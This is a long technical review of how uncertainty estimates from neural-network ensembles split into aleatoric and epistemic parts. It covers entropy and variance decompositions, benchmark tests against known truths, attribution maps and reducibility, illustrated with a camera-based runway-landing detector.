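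If one network outputs 0.95 and the other 0.05, each output has an entropy of 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32, or about 0.29 bits. The average output is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, so the epistemic part is the remaining 0.71 bits. A system that used only the average could not distinguish this case from one in which both networks output 0.5. *JUCAL* compares networks that disagree to doctors who give contradictory diagnoses, and networks that all output 0.5 to doctors who all say they cannot make a diagnosis.

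The two cases call for different actions. If both networks output 0.5, this indicates that the image is ambiguous, and more training images of the same kind would probably not help. An engineer would look for a sharper camera or another sensor, and during a flight the system could take a new picture from closer. If the networks disagree, the training data probably don't determine how to classify such patches. The engineer would then collect and label similar images, and during a flight the system could hand the decision to a person or another model. De Jong and colleagues likewise recommend taking a new picture when the object is not visible and handing the decision to a person or another model when the object is unfamiliar.

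*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that small ensembles cannot produce every combination of the aleatoric and epistemic parts. For example, if an ensemble of two networks has an aleatoric part of 0.1 bits, each network must assign almost all its probability to one class. The epistemic part is then below 0.02 bits if they favour the same class and about 0.90 bits if they favour opposite classes, with no possible values in between. With N networks, such a gap occurs only when the aleatoric part is below 1/N bits, so a larger ensemble reduces the problem.

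Larger networks tend to be more confident, so their outputs fall into this restricted range more often. In experiments by Christensen and colleagues, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20 per cent for the largest networks. The restriction explains part of that decline, so a small epistemic share does not prove that the training data are complete.

### Objections to the entropy division

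With two classes, total uncertainty cannot exceed 1 bit, so if the aleatoric part reaches 1 bit, the epistemic part must be zero. De Jong and colleagues present this as a major limitation and credit Wimmer and colleagues, whose own argument starts with the epistemic part. Before a network has any data, Wimmer and colleagues argue, an ideal measure would put both total and epistemic uncertainty at their maximum. This would leave nothing for the aleatoric part, no matter how noisy the images are.

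The formula can mislead an engineer about which source of error to fix. Suppose fog makes it impossible to tell a runway from a highway, and the training set contains no foggy images, so both kinds of uncertainty are high. If every network outputs 0.5, the formula attributes the full one bit of uncertainty to noise. The engineer might then buy a better sensor and never discover the gap in the training data.

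Wimmer and colleagues object to the interpretation, not the mathematics, because mutual information measures conflict between predictions more than ignorance. A common way to represent complete ignorance is a large ensemble whose probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The epistemic part for this ensemble is only 0.28 bits, and the aleatoric part is 0.72. The two contradictory networks in the table leave only two possibilities open, yet their epistemic part is 0.71 bits.

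The aleatoric part is also only an average of the networks' estimates. If patches like the one in the table show a runway half the time, the true aleatoric uncertainty is 1 bit, but the contradictory networks' average estimate is 0.29 bits.

Another objection is that the same disagreement counts for more when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Outputs of 0.4 and 0.6 give an epistemic part of about 0.03 bits, whereas 0.8 and 1.0 give about 0.11. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) avoids this by dividing the variance of each class label instead. For two classes, with p_m as network m's probability of a runway and p̄ as the average, the formula is

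p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_m(1 − p_m) + variance of the p_m

Both pairs of outputs now have an epistemic part of 0.01. But the total here still cannot exceed 0.25, and when two networks both output 0.5, the aleatoric part accounts for all of it. Changing the formula therefore does not solve the engineer's problem with fog. Predicted positions do not have this problem, because the variance of a position in pixels has no such limit.

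*A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022) describes a classification method that avoids the limit. Each network predicts a mean and a variance for every class score, and the method divides the variance into aleatoric and epistemic parts before converting the scores into probabilities. Both parts can then be high at once, but they no longer add up to the total after the conversion. De Jong and colleagues found in their tests that this method separated the two kinds of uncertainty less well than dividing the entropy did.

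### Comparing the prediction with reality

None of these formulas contains the correct answer, but *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) derives the standard divisions from a quantity that does, called subjective risk. Subjective risk takes outcomes drawn from the network's own predictions and measures how surprising they would be in reality. It is high when a network expects things that hardly ever happen. The usual way to evaluate a network is the reverse, taking real outcomes and measuring how well the network predicted them.

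Let q_m be the probabilities from network m, q̄ the average over all the networks, and p the true probabilities. With a logarithmic loss, the subjective risk of one network is −Σ q_m log₂ p. Averaging this over the networks simply replaces q_m with q̄, and the result can be rewritten as

−Σ q̄ log₂ p = Σ q̄ log₂(q̄/p) + H(q̄)

The last term is the total entropy, which divides as before. This gives

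expected subjective risk = grounding + mutual information + average entropy

The new term, grounding, measures how far the average prediction is from reality. If squared error replaces the logarithmic loss, the same derivation gives the variance division plus the squared distance between the average prediction and the true mean, so the two standard divisions come from different choices of loss.

The choice of loss also explains why the entropy division gives more weight to disagreements near 0 and 1. Squared error treats a difference of 0.2 the same anywhere between 0 and 1, and it limits the penalty for giving a near-zero probability to an outcome that then occurs. With the logarithmic loss, this penalty can grow without limit. Alamri and colleagues conclude that the properties Wimmer and colleagues ask for are restrictions on the choice of loss, and that no measure has to satisfy them in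 every application.

They also avoid calling the mutual information epistemic, because the formula doesn't show that more data would reduce it. They split the disagreement into a part caused by differences in the training set and a part caused by chance in training. If all the networks in an ensemble learn from the same images, their disagreement can reflect only chance in training, so the ensemble doesn't directly show how the output would change with a different set of runways.

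Grounding matters most when a network is confidently wrong. Suppose that both networks give a patch a 95 per cent probability of being a runway, but only 5 per cent of such patches are runways and the rest are highways. The total uncertainty is 0.29 bits and the epistemic part is zero, the same as if the networks were right, but the grounding term is 3.82 bits. Calculating this term requires the true probabilities p, which nobody on board knows. Alamri and colleagues could calculate it in their experiments because they knew p for the classification problem they used.

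## Whether the estimate identifies the true source

There is no reference value for how much of the uncertainty about a photograph is aleatoric and how much is epistemic. Researchers therefore test the division either by deliberately changing one kind of uncertainty and checking which part of the estimate changes, or by constructing a problem for which they know the correct values. These tests indicate how far an engineer can rely on the division when choosing between a better camera and more pictures of runways.

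### Changing one kind of uncertainty at a time

De Jong and colleagues took the first approach. They retrained networks on 1 to 100 per cent of the training data, which should change only the epistemic part, because the remaining examples are as noisy as before. In a separate experiment, they shuffled the labels of 0 to 100 per cent of the examples. This adds noise, so it should change only the aleatoric part.

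Checking only that the matching part changes cannot show whether a method identifies the source of error. A method that reported the total uncertainty twice, once under each name, would pass that check in both experiments. De Jong and colleagues therefore correlated both parts with the network's loss of accuracy in each experiment. Ideally, the correlation is 1 for the matching part and 0 for the other, and any correlation with the other part is leakage. Their score averages the four deviations from these ideal values, so 0 is perfect. Reporting the total twice would score about 0.5, because the two matching parts would have no deviation and the other two would each have a deviation of 1.

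The experiments used small photographs, pictures of clothing, measurements of wine and recordings of brain signals. Dividing the entropy gave average scores of 0.36 to 0.46, depending on how the team obtained multiple predictions. The method that predicts a variance for every class score got 0.51 to 0.73, which is no better than leaving the uncertainty undivided.

The main problem was leakage, meaning that each part of the estimate also responded to the source of error the other part should measure. With the entropy division, the aleatoric part had a correlation of about 0.6 with the accuracy lost by training on smaller datasets. On small photographs, this part usually fell as the training set shrank, although the noise in the data had not changed. Networks trained for many passes on a few images are presumably overconfident, which lowers the entropy of their outputs. With the other method,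 shuffling the labels raised both parts, and the epistemic part's correlation with the added noise exceeded 0.72.

Results were mixed on the large ImageNet collection. The table shows how strong each correlation was for an ensemble trained from scratch when the entropy division was used.

| What changed | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of training data | 0.947 (ideal: 0) | 0.974 (ideal: 1) |
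| Share of shuffled labels | 0.999 (ideal: 1) | 0.015 (ideal: 0) |

The epistemic part responded to missing data but hardly at all to noise, so an increase would have been good evidence of a gap in the data. The aleatoric part responded almost equally to both, so an engineer could not have used it alone to decide whether to suspect the labels or the size of the dataset.

Even the favorable half of this result may not hold for a network that starts from pretrained parameters, which is a common way to save training time. De Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of one pretrained network on small photographs. The copies' predictions hardly differed, and both leakage figures exceeded 0.9. Less data now raised the aleatoric part, so an engineer would have blamed noise when the real problem was a lack of images.

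These correlations describe averages over whole datasets, so a method could do well on them and still misjudge individual images. Some of the leakage may also be real, because noisier labels leave the true relation less certain even when the number of examples stays the same. For example, the average of n noisy measurements has a variance of σ²/n, which increases with the noise variance σ².

### Parts that rise and fall together

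In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh ranked individual images by their estimated aleatoric uncertainty and again by their estimated epistemic uncertainty. They then compared the two rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical. On ImageNet, all twelve methods they could test this way had a rank correlation of at least 0.78. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, eleven of the twelve reached at least 0.93. They concluded that the formulas do not separate the two kinds of uncertainty in practice.

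De Jong and colleagues reply that estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be highly correlated even when both are accurate. If blurred runways are also rare in the training data, images of them have high uncertainty of both kinds, and accurate estimates of both would be high.

How much this reply explains depends on how strongly the true uncertainties correlate. Mucsányi and colleagues expected some correlation because ambiguous images are underrepresented in ImageNet, but they put the unavoidable amount at no more than 0.45. That figure relies on the networks' own epistemic estimates, so any errors in those estimates affect it too. For CIFAR-10, *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) used about fifty human labels per image to calculate the true values and found a correlation of 0.87. The 0.93 is therefore weak evidence of failure on CIFAR-10,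 but the gap on ImageNet is harder to explain by correlation between the true values. Whatever the reason, an engineer learns little from a second estimate that ranks the images almost exactly as the first does.

Mucsányi and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between two uncertainty estimates, the entropy of an ordinary network's output and a distance from the training data in feature space. But they had fitted the distance measure using the same severity of image corruption that they later tested it on, and its advantage at spotting corrupted images disappeared at the next severity level.

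### Tests against a known truth

In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026), Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues constructed problems whose true uncertainties they could calculate. They kept the inputs of 13 real datasets but replaced the answers with ones generated from a known family of functions with known noise. After seeing a limited sample, even an ideal observer could not tell which function had produced it, but could calculate how plausible each one was. Posterior risk is the expected loss of the trained network's prediction, averaged over these plausible functions.

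With squared error, the epistemic part of posterior risk is

variance of the plausible true values + (network's prediction − their average)²

Suppose the data leave two equally plausible positions for a runway corner, pixels 100 and 104, and the network outputs 105. The plausible positions have an average of 102 and a variance of 4. The network's output is 3 pixels from that average, which adds 3² = 9, so the epistemic uncertainty is 13. The 4 comes from limited data and the 9 from the network's failure to make the best use of that data.

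The team tested 17 methods on 312 tasks, which varied in the family of functions, the noise and the coverage of the training data. The rank correlation between estimated and true uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. The two best methods were based on Gaussian processes, statistical models that become less certain with distance from the training data. Every method's estimates followed the first term of the epistemic uncertainty more closely than the sum of both terms, so they tended to miss the network's systematic error.

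This benchmark also allows a fairer test of whether the two parts are too closely linked. The true aleatoric uncertainty and the variance of the plausible values had an average correlation of 0.42. The two parts estimated by an ordinary ensemble had a correlation of 0.36, so by this standard they were not too closely linked. For one other method the correlation was 1.00. Wizgall and colleagues note that low excess correlation does not make an estimate accurate, and they found that ranking methods by this measure gave a different order from ranking them by agreement with the truth. They tested only predictions of numbers from tabular data, so the figures do not transfer directly to classifying images.

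Paplhám and colleagues worked with real images and treated the distribution of human labels as the truth. They measured regret, which is the network's expected loss minus the lowest expected loss any predictor could achieve. If 45 of 50 people call a patch a runway, the reference probability is 0.9. A network that outputs 0.6 has an expected logarithmic loss of 0.80 bits, while the best possible output, 0.9, has an expected loss of 0.47 bits. The 0.47 bits are the aleatoric part, and the remaining 0.33 bits are the regret.

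The researchers tested fourteen methods on ten datasets. On most of these, the images with the highest total loss also had the highest regret, so the researchers could not tell from them whether separate estimates are useful. Total loss and regret clearly differed on two datasets, but the second estimate added little there. The researchers measured how far each method was from the best possible trade-off between total loss and regret. Combining a method's two estimates typically brought it only 4 per cent closer on one dataset and 9 per cent closer on the other than using the better estimate alone.

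Regret combines approximation, estimation and optimisation errors, so an engineer could not tell from even a perfect estimate of it whether to collect more images or change the network. Regret can also be low by luck, when a network is right about a runway on which it had almost no data. Posterior risk stays high in that case, because other answers remain plausible.

Both studies warn against the popular shortcut of judging an epistemic estimate by how well it picks out unfamiliar inputs. On the small photographs, Paplhám and colleagues found almost no relation between methods' rankings on that task and their rankings at identifying regret. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on white wines and had them pick out red ones. When the researchers chose red wines that were no further from the training data than the white ones, the methods that had best followed the true uncertainty hardly responded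 to them.

Rankings of methods can also depend on the amount of data. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares whole predictions rather than their aleatoric and epistemic parts. With 50 training examples from one dataset, dropout was almost certainly better than an ensemble, but with 200 it was almost certainly worse.

### What disagreement between networks measures

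The tests above measure how well epistemic estimates perform, but not why they fail. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves two results about ensembles, each for a different kind of training.

The first result concerns a problem with a hidden coin toss. For example, an airport might follow either of two equally likely marking conventions. A certain stripe marks the start of the runway 90 per cent of the time under one convention and 10 per cent under the other, and no available picture reveals which applies. The best estimate of the probability that the stripe marks the start is therefore 50 per cent, with an entropy of 1 bit. Someone who knew the convention would answer 90 or 10 per cent, with an entropy of 0.47 bits. The difference of 0.53 bits, or 0.368 nats, the unit Young uses, is epistemic uncertainty.

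If an outcome's probability is equally likely to be 90 or 10 per cent, an ensemble would represent that uncertainty correctly if half its networks output 90 per cent and the other half 10 per cent. But training pushes each network towards the best single answer, 50 per cent, so they stop disagreeing. In Young's experiment with ensembles of eight small networks, the epistemic estimate fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the true value remained 0.368. The early estimate was also unreliable, because it came from the networks' random starting parameters. By the end, dividing the entropy into epistemic uncertainty and noise would have attributed almost all the uncertainty to noise.

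The proof needs three conditions:

- The networks must be able to represent the best possible prediction, and no other prediction may do equally well.
- Further training must bring every network ever closer to that prediction.
- The measure of disagreement must change smoothly and be zero when all the networks agree, as both standard measures do.

This kind of training covers many versions of a problem, and the result of the coin flip varies between them. Some networks are trained this way to make predictions from a small dataset supplied as input. A runway detector trained once on one collection of images is closer to Young's second case.

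The second result covers a linear model with more parameters than training examples, so many settings of the parameters fit the data perfectly. Suppose such a model predicts a corner position as w₁ times one feature plus w₂ times another, and the second feature is zero in every training image. Training never changes w₂, so it keeps its random starting value. If the starting values have a standard deviation of α and a new image has a second feature of 3, the ensemble's variance for that image is 9α², which is 0.09 when α = 0.1 and 9 when α = 1. The engineer chose α to make training run well, and α does not depend on how much information the data contain about w₂.

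Young's general formula gives the ensemble's variance as α² times the squared length of the part of the input that the training data do not cover. If the true parameters come from a similar distribution with standard deviation τ, the correct variance has τ² in place of α². The ensemble's variance is therefore wrong by a factor of (α/τ)², which can be far above or far below 1. Simulated ensembles of 256 models matched the formula with a median error of 1.9 per cent.

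This second failure is milder than the first. The factor is the same for every input, so the ensemble still ranks inputs correctly by epistemic uncertainty, and a single constant would correct the scale if anyone knew τ. In the first case, the ensemble members don't disagree at all, so rescaling can't help. The second proof assumes noiseless data, a linear model and training until the fit is perfect. Young places practical ensembles, whose training often stops early, between the two cases.

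### Errors that all the networks share

Disagreement between networks also does not reveal a mistake that they all make. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, who showed in *Position* how regularisation can pull networks away from the true relation, also describe how this affects the estimate. Suppose regularisation makes every network place a corner 2 pixels too far left in a certain type of training image, where the true noise has a variance of 1. Each network learns its variance from its squared errors, which average 1 + 2² = 5. The networks agree, so the epistemic part is zero and the formula attributes all 5 to noise, although 4 of it comes from the model.

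The effect appeared in an artificial problem with a single input. In one region the true function oscillated rapidly with almost no noise, and an ensemble failed to learn the oscillations. The ensemble's estimate there showed substantial noise and little epistemic uncertainty, when it should have been almost entirely epistemic.

Wrong labels can affect the estimate even less. If the labels of all images of this type are 2 pixels too far left and the networks learn them perfectly, the errors measured against those labels have a variance of only 1, so neither part of the estimate rises.

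Ensembles also miss some of the variation they are meant to capture, because their networks usually share one training set. To measure the variation due to both the choice of training set and chance in training, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 datasets from their artificial problem and trained ten networks on each. An ensemble of ten networks trained on one dataset showed less variation than these 200 networks. Giving each network in an ensemble a different random sample of the same dataset did not eliminate the difference, because such samples contain only data from the original set.

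They advise engineers in safety-critical fields to check for bias separately, using expert judgement or images kept out of training, and to combine several estimation methods. They also recommend treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound on the reducible uncertainty. Young's second result shows that this last rule can fail, because large random starting values can also make the estimate too high.

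In *Can We Trust Our Models?*, Hoarau (2026) proposes a check that can expose shared errors. It groups images that receive the same set of probabilities from an ensemble's networks, and compares those probabilities with how often the answer is yes in that group. The average squared distance between the probabilities and that frequency should equal the variance of the probabilities. If two networks both output 0.95 for a group of patches and only 5 per cent of them are runways, the average squared distance is 0.81 and the variance is 0, so the ensemble fails. An ensemble passes only if its average output matches the true frequency in every such group.

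The check needs labelled images and works on groups. If a group contains runways that the ensemble underrates and highways that it overrates, the mistakes can cancel out. Hoarau also proves that when an ensemble passes, the amount of disagreement gives no information about the answer beyond what the average output gives. Disagreement therefore cannot reveal any bias hidden inside a group.

Shared errors are a particular danger on unfamiliar images. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in another paper entitled *Position*, note that all the networks in an ensemble can extrapolate confidently to the same wrong answer. They trained five networks on photographs of animals and vehicles and added pictures of house numbers to the test. The house numbers tended to have high total uncertainty, but their epistemic uncertainty was not systematically higher than that of the familiar photographs. The epistemic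 part of the entropy, which measures disagreement among the networks, also cannot exceed log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, when there are five networks, so a slightly unfamiliar image and a completely unfamiliar one can receive similar values.

### Tracing uncertainty to parts of the input

Even a correct division of the uncertainty into two parts would give an engineer only rough guidance. Attribution methods are meant to be more specific. Researchers developed them to calculate how much each pixel or measurement contributes to a network's output, and some now use them to calculate how much each contributes to the uncertainty. For a picture of a runway, the result would be a map that might highlight a patch of glare at the far end.

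Such maps can mean different things. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) points out that one family of methods can divide up a network's actual errors, the width of its predicted range or its variance, and that this choice determines which aspect of uncertainty the map explains. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) uses reconstruction errors, so each feature's share of the uncertainty depends on how badly a model reconstructs that feature.

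In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) tested an approach that suits ensembles. It calculates an attribution map for each network, then takes the variance of each pixel's contribution across the networks. Pixels that the networks weight very differently receive a high share of the uncertainty.

A weakness of the approach is that its map can show uncertainty even when the networks agree on the output. Suppose the left half of an image contributes 3 to one network's output and the right half contributes 1, while in another network the contributions are reversed. Both outputs are 4, but each half's contribution has a variance of 1, so the map shows uncertainty in both halves. A map with one number per pixel leaves out the covariance between the halves, which is −1 here. The covariance enters the total variance twice and cancels the two variances.

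In one test, Schiller and colleagues disturbed part of the input and checked whether it rose in the ranking of features by their share of the uncertainty. A feature that climbs from tenth place to third scores (10 − 3)/10 = 0.7, and one that drops from tenth to fourteenth scores −0.4. On a dataset with 11 measurements per wine, they set one measurement at a time to four standard deviations above its average. Methods that use the network's gradients, which measure how sharply the output responds to small changes in each input, scored about 0.7. Two popular methods based on random sampling scored about −0.5 and −2.0, meaning the disturbed measurement typically fell in the ranking.

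The team inverted the colours of 25 small patches on images of handwritten digits, then scored how well each method's uncertainty map reflected the expected sources of uncertainty. Every method it tried had a negative average score, between −0.14 and −0.44, although the maps were almost identical when the team repeated the calculation. The test assumes that an inverted patch must become a main source of uncertainty, which may not hold for every patch. The result is still a concern for camera-based landing systems, because photographs of runways are far more complex than these images. A second measure of the same property showed almost no correlation with the first, so it is unclear how engineers should judge such a map.

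There is some evidence that attribution can help. Schiller and colleagues report that Bley and colleagues, who devised the ensemble approach, used it to find features that were underrepresented in the training data. Retraining on an improved dataset then reduced the uncertainty, although this does not prove that the network made fewer errors.

An uncertainty estimate can highlight an input that isn't faulty. *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (2026) studies a network that corrects gyroscope readings. One of the gyroscope's axes consistently received the largest share of the predicted noise, but it also contributed most to the correction. The result may therefore show which input the network relies on most, rather than a problem with that sensor. Schiller and colleagues give a similar example, in which the price of an unusually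 large house is uncertain because of its size, even though size is also the best guide to the price.

Attributions also become less reliable where epistemic uncertainty is high. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) added meaningless random features to several datasets and measured how much of each prediction the attributions assigned to them. The share was much larger when the epistemic estimate was high. The study tested attributions of predictions, but the ensemble approach builds its uncertainty maps from these. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) recommends rejecting attributions when epistemic uncertainty is high and reporting only that the model lacks training. An engineer who followed this recommendation would lose the finer diagnosis for the images that most need one.

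### Tracing uncertainty to training examples

An engineer might also want to know which training images cause the uncertainty. The direct method is to leave an image out, retrain the network and see how the estimate for the puzzling runway changes. Dario and colleagues trained their detector on 6,410 images, so testing every image this way with an ensemble of five networks would take more than 32,000 training runs. Influence functions approximate the result without retraining by calculating how the parameters would shift if one example counted slightly less. The calculation assumes that training has reached a well-defined minimum of the loss, an assumption that often fails for large networks.

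Leaving out whole runways is more practical. With 22 runways and five networks, it takes 110 training runs. The change has to be larger than the variation between runs on identical data, so the engineer may need to repeat each run several times. A large effect would justify checking the omitted runway's labels but would not prove them wrong, because omitting a correctly labelled runway with unusual markings could have the same effect.

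This method is least suited to finding missing data. If the training set contains no desert runways, there is no desert image to leave out. At best, an engineer can look at which existing runways most affect the prediction for a desert runway and judge whether they resemble it closely enough to support that prediction.

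## What makes an uncertainty reducible

An engineer who has traced an uncertainty to its source still has to find out whether any available action would lower it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the true relation between input and output, and there may be no way to learn that relation. Many researchers nevertheless judge whether an uncertainty is reducible by its type alone. A standard survey, Hüllermeier and Waegeman's *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), describes epistemic uncertainty as the reducible part of the total and aleatoric uncertainty as the irreducible part.

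### The usual argument

The reasoning behind the common view has four steps:

1. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge.
2. People can acquire knowledge that they lack.
3. So they can remove epistemic uncertainty.
4. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness. There is nothing further to learn about it, so nobody can remove it.

Step 1 is only a definition. Step 2 is true of most things an engineer might want to know, but it doesn't specify how to acquire the knowledge, and authors differ on this. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Prediction* (Sale, Javanmardi and Hüllermeier, 2025) says only that epistemic uncertainty is reducible in principle. Kendall and Gal (2017), whose definition Young calls the most cited in the field, describe it as uncertainty that "can be explained away given enough data". Engineers usually take "enough data" to mean more examples like the ones they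 already have.

Gruber and colleagues trace how the meaning of reducible uncertainty narrowed. At first, the missing knowledge could include expert judgement, additional variables and the correct type of model. Once deep networks seemed flexible enough to represent any relation, only the right parameters appeared to be missing, and more training data would supply them.

Step 4 has a similar gap, because an outcome that is random given one set of inputs may be predictable given another. The usual example is a die roll.

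### The die

A gambler cannot predict the roll of a fair die. The variance of the result is 35/12, or about 2.92, and rolling the die a thousand times beforehand does not lower it. Those rolls would help only if the gambler were unsure whether the die was fair. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* draws the same distinction for the wind load on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its long-term statistics from limited records, so more records improve the estimate without making the next gust predictable.

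Gruber and colleagues point out that someone who measured a die's initial position and every rotation could predict the result exactly, so the variance given those measurements is zero. A cruder device might reveal only whether the die will land on 1 to 3 or on 4 to 6, which would remove 2.25 of the variance and leave 0.67. Because the die is the same each time, Gruber and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of uncertainty can be distinguished only for a given model and given data.

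Structural reliability engineers had reached a similar view earlier. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise. In *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) make the boundary depend on the available experiments instead of on what the modeller foresees. This boundary is easier to check in a safety review, since two engineers can inspect the same equipment even if they have different plans for it.

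Whether an uncertainty is reducible can change during a single landing. The uncertainty about a runway corner is aleatoric given a blurred picture taken from three miles out, but the aircraft can reduce it by taking a sharper picture some seconds later. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, discuss the same puzzle with a chatbot that can ask the user a follow-up question. The uncertainty is irreducible given only what the user has written so far, but the chatbot can reduce it if it is allowed to ask.

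Confusing the two descriptions leads to contradictions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues cite a method that measures how much a clarification from the user would reduce a language model's uncertainty. In the original work, this quantity is classified as aleatoric, and therefore irreducible, but asking the user is also suggested as a way to reduce it.

An engineer rarely has to settle whether all randomness is really ignorance, as the die might suggest. A report on earthquake hazards, quoted in a review by the US National Academies, attributes that view to the probability theorists de Finetti and DeGroot. Haußmann and colleagues object that standard quantum mechanics makes some events, such as radioactive decay, random by physical law. Photons also reach a camera at random, but the detector only has to locate a corner, and a longer exposure averages out much of the randomness.

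### Knowledge that more data cannot supply

The die example undermines step 4, because measuring the throw removes uncertainty that was aleatoric for the gambler. Young's paper challenges step 3 by describing an epistemic uncertainty that no amount of ordinary training data can reduce.

The construction has two kinds of input and a hidden bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. All the training examples are of the first kind, and their labels are fair coin tosses unrelated to the hidden bit. The label of every input of the second kind equals the hidden bit, and the network has to predict the label of one of these inputs.

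Suppose that on a country's old runways, a certain stripe marks the start of the runway half the time, with no pattern. A new national rule, which applies only to new runways, states either that the stripe always marks the start or that it never does. The engineers consider both versions equally likely. All their training images show old runways, and now the aircraft is approaching a new one.

Suppose the engineers have labelled n old runways. Whichever version of the rule is in force, the probability of getting exactly that series of labels is (1/2)^n. Bayes' rule then gives

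P(always | labels) = ½(½)^n / [½(½)^n + ½(½)^n] = ½

The (½)^n cancels, so the answer does not depend on n. After seeing a million old runways, the engineers know no more about the rule than they did at the start. Their uncertainty about the stripe on the new runway is 1 bit, and none of it is aleatoric, because anyone who knew the rule would know the answer. A single labelled picture of a new runway would reveal the rule and remove the whole bit.

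A network with the correct probabilities would output 50 per cent for both old and new runways. On an old runway, this reflects aleatoric uncertainty, because knowing the rule would not help, while on a new runway it reflects ignorance of the rule. Young adds that calibration checks cannot reveal the problem, because 50 per cent is the correct probability when averaged over the two possible rules.

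Young uses the construction to prove that the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty is incompatible with the standard definition. The measure is the mutual information between the hidden quantity and the answer, which here is the full bit. Under the definition, uncertainty is epistemic only if it vanishes with more training data, and this bit never does. If all uncertainty is either epistemic or aleatoric, the bit is therefore aleatoric by definition, but the aleatoric part is zero under the measure.

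Coin tosses are an extreme example, but the argument holds for any hidden quantity that affects the answers only outside the range of the training data. For example, a camera fault that appears only in freezing air does not affect pictures taken in summer.

### Acquisition classes and three kinds of uncertainty

Young resolves the contradiction by requiring engineers to specify which data they could collect. An acquisition plan is a policy for gathering further observations, which can depend on earlier observations. An acquisition class is the set of plans that count as available, including the plan to collect nothing further.

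Let EU be the present epistemic uncertainty about an answer. For an acquisition class A, let EU_∞(A) be the lowest expected epistemic uncertainty that plans in A can reach or approach, with any number of observations. Adding plans to the class can only lower this value or leave it unchanged. If "same" stands for unlimited further examples from the training distribution, and "wider" for a class that also permits other sources, then

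sample-reducible uncertainty = EU − EU_∞(same)

mechanism-reducible uncertainty = EU_∞(same) − EU_∞(wider)

With aleatoric uncertainty, this makes three kinds.

| Kind | What would reduce it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Different inputs, such as a closer picture | Whether the stripe marks the start on an old runway |
| Sample-reducible epistemic | More data of the same kind | How to locate the corners of ordinary runways after training on only a few |
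| Mechanism-reducible epistemic | Data from a different source | Whether the stripe marks the start on a new runway |

Reducing one kind of epistemic uncertainty requires more data, while reducing the other requires different data. It is impossible to tell from a single number for epistemic uncertainty which is needed.

The scheme is complete only if the wider class is wide enough. If no new runway has opened yet and nobody will disclose the rule, EU_∞(wider) is still 1 bit. That uncertainty is epistemic, but no available observation reduces it, so it belongs to neither of Young's two epistemic categories. The engineers must also know that an unknown rule exists. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) places ontological uncertainty, which concerns things missing from the model, outside this kind of analysis.

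### When the missing cases are rare

Training data often contain a few examples of the missing kind. Suppose a share η of the runways in the engineers' source are new. The chance that n randomly chosen runways include no new ones is (1 − η)^n. The uncertainty is 1 bit in that case and zero otherwise, so its expected value is (1 − η)^n bits.

On average, the engineers must label 1/η runways to reach the first new one, or 100 runways if 1 per cent are new. The training set of Dario and colleagues had 22 runways, which would still leave an expected uncertainty of 0.80 bits. Having 6,410 pictures of those runways does not reduce it, because more pictures of an old runway contain no information about the rule.

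The same dependence on 1/η appears when the rule has exceptions. Let ε be the share of new runways that break it. Young proves that at least a quarter of the original epistemic uncertainty remains as long as

nη(1 − 2ε)² ≤ ½

With η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, this holds for up to 78 runways.

Going directly to new runways is far more efficient than ordinary collection. With 10 per cent exceptions, the epistemic uncertainty starts at 0.53 bits and the aleatoric uncertainty is 0.47 bits. Labelling one new runway lowers the expected epistemic uncertainty to 0.21 bits, labelling two lowers it to 0.12, and labelling three lowers it to 0.06. The engineers would have to label about 300 runways on average to come across three new ones by ordinary collection.

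For any η above zero, the textbook definition is correct, because unlimited data of the same kind would eventually remove the epistemic uncertainty, but an engineer who can afford data from only 50 runways would still be wrong to rely on the definition.

### The value of one observation

Young also derives how much a single observation Z changes the epistemic uncertainty about an answer Y. With J as the hidden quantity, and everything conditional on the existing data,

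expected reduction = I(J; Z) − I(J; Z | Y)

The first term is the information that Z provides about J. The second is the information about J that Z would still provide to someone who already knew the answer. The proof counts the information that Y and Z jointly provide about J in two different orders:

I(J; Z) + I(J; Y | Z) = I(J; Y) + I(J; Z | Y)

I(J; Y) is the epistemic uncertainty before the observation and I(J; Y | Z) is the expected epistemic uncertainty after it, so rearranging the equation gives the result.

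For an old runway, both terms are zero, and the observation provides no information. For the first new runway with 10 per cent exceptions, the terms are 0.53 and 0.21 bits, and their difference of 0.32 bits is the drop found above. An observation can therefore provide a lot of information about the hidden quantity and still improve the prediction very little.

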